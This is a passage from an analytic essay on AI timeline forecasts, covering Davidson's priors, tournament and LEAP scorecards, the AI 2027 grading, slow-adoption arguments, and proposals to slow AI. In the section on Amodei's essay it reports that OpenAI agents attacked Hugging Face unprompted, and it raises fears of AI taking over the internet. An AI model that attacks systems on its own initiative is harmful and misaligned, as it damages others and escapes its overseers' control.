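| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting computing power instead of years nearly quadruples Davidson's central estimate, because he expected computing power to grow very quickly. His more cautious projection allowed for a roughly 2,000-fold increase in the computing power used for the largest training run between 2020 and 2036. Actual growth has been faster. By 2025, Grok 4 had used about 1,700 times as much computing power as GPT-3.

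Davidson combined the three versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. When he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which has since proved correct, the chance by 2036 fell to 4.6%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) stresses that these results depend very heavily on the choice of reference classes.

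### Why current evidence should count for more

Davidson designed his estimate for someone who had lived in isolation since 1956. Each year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI can do. Their forecast in 2026 would therefore not depend on how capable AI systems short of AGI had become.

A forecaster can adjust Davidson's figure to account for AI progress since 2020. Suppose that progress is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, so a 4.6% chance becomes 49%. If the progress is only five times as likely, the chance becomes 19%. A sceptic could defend the lower figure by arguing that we would see the same mathematical proofs even if AI were going to master problems with checkable answers and then stall on everything else. Most of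 the dispute is therefore about how to interpret recent progress, and the 70 years without AGI do little to resolve it.

Davidson wrote that his framework is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. By 2023 he was using his revision of Cotra's computing-power model instead. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky concluded from Davidson's report that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI arrives soon, because AI research has a short history and investment is rising quickly.

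### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
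|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Four questions are a small sample, and these are related, so one unexpected advance could make AI better at all of them. But both groups were wrong in the same direction on all four.

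Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. But individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the groups' median forecasts did not clearly beat it either. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not help much with a technology that is improving exponentially, especially if the forecaster assumes that little will change.

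### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Researchers made an even larger mistake about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, or 29 years away. OpenAI's models solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

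Todd was wrong about this too. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected unsolved problems to be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and in October 2026 he compared the panel's forecasts with what had happened. The revenue result below uses the companies' latest figures.

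| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on software tasks | Most panellists: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
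| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | About $130 billion in November 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical panellist was even further off. He did better on time horizons, predicting six hours by the end of the year. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies was probably too high.

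Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. When a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, people see a gain of two percentage points and expect another two. If the underlying trend is exponential, the score will double again to 8% over the next period of the same length, and then to 16%.

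A group with much earlier timelines made more accurate predictions. In a survey on AI progress during 2025, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the group's median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
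| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts looked only a year ahead, which made them easier than most of LEAP's. The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly because of when people answered. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. By the end of that year, o3 had scored 24%, already beating that group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

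Respondents who expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030 made slightly less accurate short-term forecasts than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on short-term forecasts therefore doesn't show which side is right about AGI. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how soon such scores will lead to changes in the rest of the economy.

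### Company leaders' dates

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, usually by only a little. Their predictions for the next six months would have been quite accurate as predictions for the next six to 18 months. That record is better than complaints about hype usually imply, and much better than the superforecasters'.

But their boldest predictions failed. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Three months after that deadline, no leading model could score 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people could solve.

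Other predicted dates have not arrived yet. Amodei predicted AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all things by the end of 2027. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Todd's rule of thumb suggests that such predictions will come true somewhat late, but he derived it from predictions about the next few months. Seeing unreleased models every day probably helps company leaders make those short-term predictions, but it may not help much in predicting when AI will transform the economy.

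Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains many specific predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with what had happened and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

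Results on individual measures varied widely. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value by October 2025. The estimated boost AI gave to AI research was also lower than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025.

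These scores can depend heavily on which forecast the results are compared with. The measured 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. The forecasters averaged by category, but a simple average of all the individual predictions gives an overall score of 75%.

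By July 2026 they had raised their own estimate to about 75% based on newer data. Todd cites a range of 70–90% from the AI Futures Project's August update. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The table shows when the same events would happen if progress from April 2025, when the scenario came out, ran at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace.

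| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the dates implied by progress at 65% of the scenario's pace back to mid-2028 and mid-2030, to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Even progress at 65% does not support a forecast of the 2040s, because progress would have to average less than a fifth of the scenario's pace to delay superintelligence until 2040.

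The forecasters graded their own predictions, and most of those they could grade were about test scores, revenue and computing power. The grades so far cannot confirm the scenario's most important claims, that AI will take over AI research and that progress will then accelerate enormously, because those claims concern the next two years.

### Driverless cars, radiology and jobs

Predictions about AI in the physical world and in whole occupations have mostly been too early. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. AI researchers had expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, according to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Machines could not do this by then, but AI could write simple Python algorithms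 about five years earlier than the researchers had forecast.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

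The predictions failed for different reasons. Driverless cars were late mainly because the technology was not reliable enough. Hinton was closer to right about the technology, but he treated one task as the whole job. More capable AI should help with reliability, but it would help less with automating a whole job if employers, patients or the law insist on a human.

As Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on total employment or GDP. Some respondents to the survey on 2025 wrongly predicted that public concern would rise sharply as AI disrupted the job market. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. There is no sign of this yet, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

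### Whether errors about benchmarks carry over to the economy

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's abilities, but their past errors can't be used mechanically to correct other forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, researchers overestimated the wait for AI to solve a famous mathematics problem by a factor of about 17. The same survey put machines that beat people at every task about 17 years away. Dividing that wait by 17 gives the end of 2025, which has passed without such machines. Dividing it by two gives 2033, but we can't tell from past errors which number to use.

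Some of the reasons for the errors apply only to tests. Companies train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and people misjudge how quickly scores climb once they start to rise. Neither reason helps to predict real-world changes, such as when a hospital will reorganise its staff. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risks from AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute found little reason to trust one side more about the distant future.

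Forecasts of other kinds of change have often been too optimistic. According to an Open Philanthropy analysis of AI predictions in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon removal has little to do with software, but it shows how slowly new equipment can spread even when many people want it.

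Revenue is the best evidence against longer timelines. Patel has argued that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks most of the 2025 results fit this pattern, except revenue, which was almost twice what a group of unusually optimistic forecasters expected. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure in a year would have given only $19 billion, compared with the actual $30 billion. Workers also used AI more than the LEAP panel had predicted.

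This should move forecasts of economic transformation somewhat earlier, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is still only about 0.1% of world output. If it doubled twice more, it would still be less than half a percent. A forecaster who was badly wrong about revenue in 2026 could therefore still be right that most jobs will change slowly.

The tournament's next set of questions, due to be resolved in 2030, will be a better test because it includes labour-force participation in rich countries. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

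## Delays from slow adoption, regulation and deliberate slowdown

AI that can do most jobs will not transform the economy until people use it for those jobs. Scott Alexander gave only a 50% chance that this delay, the "diffusion gap", would last under ten years, so even if capable AI arrives in the early 2030s, it could take until the 2040s to change the world. Companies and governments could also slow AI down on purpose. Either delay could happen even if chips, money and data stay plentiful.

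### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes four steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products that use it. People and firms adopt the products, and then the technology spreads so widely that organisations, customs and laws change. A better model speeds up only the first step. A hospital still has to choose software that uses the model, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

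AI is adopted most slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because testers can easily miss a fault in a complicated model. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already found as successful predictions.

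AI adoption faces obstacles in lower-risk work too. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to work out for itself how to use AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to work AI can't yet do, which would spread the automation of today's jobs over a long period.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns against confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the capable agents of 2026, but they show how long people can go without using a better tool that is already available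 to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they give no date for the transformation and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They write that a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore do little to refute it. Fast growth in revenue and the use of AI at work is better evidence against it.

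### Electricity in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). But electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machines in 1899, and steam still provided around 80% in 1900. David (1990) found that electric motors took roughly another two decades to reach half. By 1929 they provided about 78%.

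Factory owners took a long time to realize what electric motors made possible. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, some used a separate motor for each group of machines. Owners could get rid of the shafts only once every machine had its own motor. They could then move to a lighter single-storey building and arrange the machines in the order the work required.

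The gains came mostly after that last change. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Owners had waited because it didn't pay to scrap a factory that still worked, and many switched only when they built new ones in the 1920s.

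If AI kept to the same schedule from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, it would not reach the halfway point until the late 2050s. However, part of the delay had causes other than the need to reorganise factories. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities built large central power stations. Industrial wages also rose by 50–70% relative to prices after mass immigration from Europe ended, and David and Wright attribute some of the productivity surge to changes in the labour market.

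### Tasks that limit the rest

Some economists expect growth to stay slow even after firms adopt AI widely, because tasks that AI can't do will limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity while the output of every other task stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by:

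(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP. As in the formula for AI research, σ measures substitution, here how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI automates tasks that make up a third of GDP, and σ is 0.5. The first bracket is 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 and the exponent is 1, so output rises by 50%, even though a third of the economy has become infinitely productive.

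| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1% more | 2% more | 6% more |
| A third (about half of all labour) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, automating about half of all paid work adds less than a fifth to output, roughly as much as nine years of ordinary 2% annual growth.

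This calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The increase would be smaller if they needed years of retraining.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (In practice, an infinite result means that the model has stopped being useful.)

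Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario gives little support to the view that change will be slow, because 10% growth would be about five times the American norm. Their historical estimates are also uncertain. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the estimated gap between machines' and workers' yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

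*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. But people who accept the model can still disagree about its inputs. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The formula can't settle that disagreement, because the date when AI will be able to do the last few tasks is one of its inputs.

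### How much businesses use AI

The best official figures come from a US Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% said they had, and 20–23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using it, according to Poleg's *Data Dashboard*.

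Surveys of workers give higher adoption figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work. Employees often start using a chatbot before their employer has any plan for it, and someone who asks it one question a week may count as a user.

The growth of adoption is harder to measure. Allen found that the share of firms using AI rose 68% in the year to September 2025. But in November the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking whether they used it in any business function, so the older and newer figures aren't comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026). If the share really rose from 17% to 20% between December and May, half of firms would use AI by the second half of 2028 at the same percentage growth rate, or by about 2030 if the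 share kept rising by the same number of points. Many of those firms would be using it to do one part of an old process a little more cheaply, as early factory owners used motors.

The effect on productivity has probably been small so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI made people about a quarter more productive in the hours they used it. By the end of 2025, AI was helping with about 5.7% of work. If the gain per hour of use stayed the same, that would raise productivity by about 1.4% in total, or roughly half a percent a year since ChatGPT's launch. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. However, models have improved so much since 2024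 that the estimate of a quarter may now be too low.

Economists also disagree about how much AI will add to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite one 2024 estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and a reply that put it at 0.7 points after changing some of the assumptions. Neither increase would be transformative. As for jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have suffered substantial losses, but total employment has not clearly changed.

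### When AI doesn't need wide adoption

AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. Sixteen years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors provided less than 5% of factory power, whereas AI was helping with 5.7% of work three years after ChatGPT's launch. A firm can use AI over its existing internet connection, without rebuilding anything, and can use the AI to write the software that connects it to the firm's other systems. The comparison is imperfect, because powering a machine is a bigger change than helping someone write an email.

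New firms can also move faster than old ones. In the 1920s the largest gains came from new factories, and an entrepreneur today can design a company around AI from the start instead of persuading an existing one to reorganise. That should work well in software or marketing, but it will be much slower where newcomers need a licence, as in medicine, and impossible where they can't enter at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

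The strongest reply is that AI companies are the customers who matter most. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers much more productive, AI progress speeds up even if no hospital or law firm buys it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI designs can't remove obstacles outside the AI, such as the time a drug trial takes. In 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone builds such AI. METR's finding that AI has helped to double Anthropic's pace of progress makes that concession much more important.

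Whether this reply succeeds depends on what counts as transformative. Toby Ord's threshold is a system that could take over the world and double the speed of science. Such a system might exist inside one company while work in most offices continues as before. But an economy that grows ten times as fast needs factories, power stations and permits. AI may also need less adoption to cause harm than to bring benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because one person who misuses AI to hack the financial system can damage everything that depends on it.

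### Amodei's call to slow down

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, but this assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. In the second half of 2026, the people with the most power to slow it began to say that they should.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to the Romanian news report *„Trebuie să încetinim ritmul”* (Mediafax). He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," as quoted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults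 could take over the entire internet.

Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards.
- Democratic and authoritarian governments reach agreements with each other, possibly including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

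Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability would help a great deal, according to Income Magazine's Romanian report *Şeful Anthropic cere încetinirea dezvoltării AI*.

Sam Altman agreed that companies "need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The most direct argument against their position comes from people who doubt that AI is so dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning* reports that Amodei himself shares one of the usual concerns about slowing down, that building AI too slowly could leave it in the hands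 of authoritarian powers.

There is little sign of a slowdown so far. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, an example of outside scrutiny, but it began a month before the essay and found that Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic raised about $118 billion that month, much of which it will need for computing power.

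AI companies may become more cautious about releasing models. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Keeping a model inside the company would delay its effect on other people's jobs, but not AI research if the company's own researchers kept using it.

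### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040* ("Plan A"). The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central idea as a slowdown that gives the world time to prepare, since the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

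The plan would delay superintelligence by ten years but still bring transformative AI by the mid-2030s, so the date in the title does not imply slow change. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy under the plan still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Doubling every year is far faster than growth in the industrial revolution.

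It also requires rival governments to agree on and verify limits on their most valuable technology. One reader of the announcement objected that it assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader thought a government that did accept this view would more likely take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands. A takeover could speed up or slow down AI development, depending on what the government wanted.

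### What Congress could do

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Congress may now move somewhat faster, because Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

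If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, or would have to wait for a new president in January 2029, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to arrive. Even if a law passed, it might not slow research. Candidates campaigned mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Congress could act on all of those without limiting how fast companies improve their models, and such laws would mostly delay adoption.

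### How a possible pause changes a forecast

A forecast that assumes no slowdown estimates how soon developers could build transformative AI. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster also has to consider whether development will slow. For example, someone might think AGI is technically possible by 2029 but expect it later because governments may intervene first.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause that starts at the beginning of 2028, stops all progress for ten years and then lets it resume where it left off. These numbers are only an illustration. For any date after the pause would have ended, the chance that AGI has arrived is:

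0.7 × (chance by that date without a pause) + 0.3 × (chance by ten years earlier without a pause)

For dates during the pause, the second term uses the chance that AGI arrived before 2028. The table applies this to two invented forecasts, an early one with its median at the end of 2029 and a broad one with its median at the end of 2032.

| AGI by the end of | Early, no pause | Early, 30% chance of pause | Broad, no pause | Broad, 30% chance of pause |
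|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 70% | 52% | 40% | 31% |
| 2035 | 90% | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| 2040 | 94% | 87% | 74% | 64% |
| 2050 | 98% | 97% | 88% | 84% |

The early forecaster's median moves back by less than a year, to late 2030, but the chance that AGI arrives after 2035 more than triples, from 10% to 34%. The broad forecaster's median moves back by just over five years, to early 2038. The same possible pause shifts the early median less because the cumulative probability of AGI rises much more steeply around the median in the early forecast than in the broad one.

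A real slowdown would probably be less complete than this. Companies might keep improving their chips and methods during a pause and make up some of the lost time afterward. If every company instead followed Amodei's advice and gained the one or two years he hopes for, the early forecaster's median would move to 2030 or 2031.
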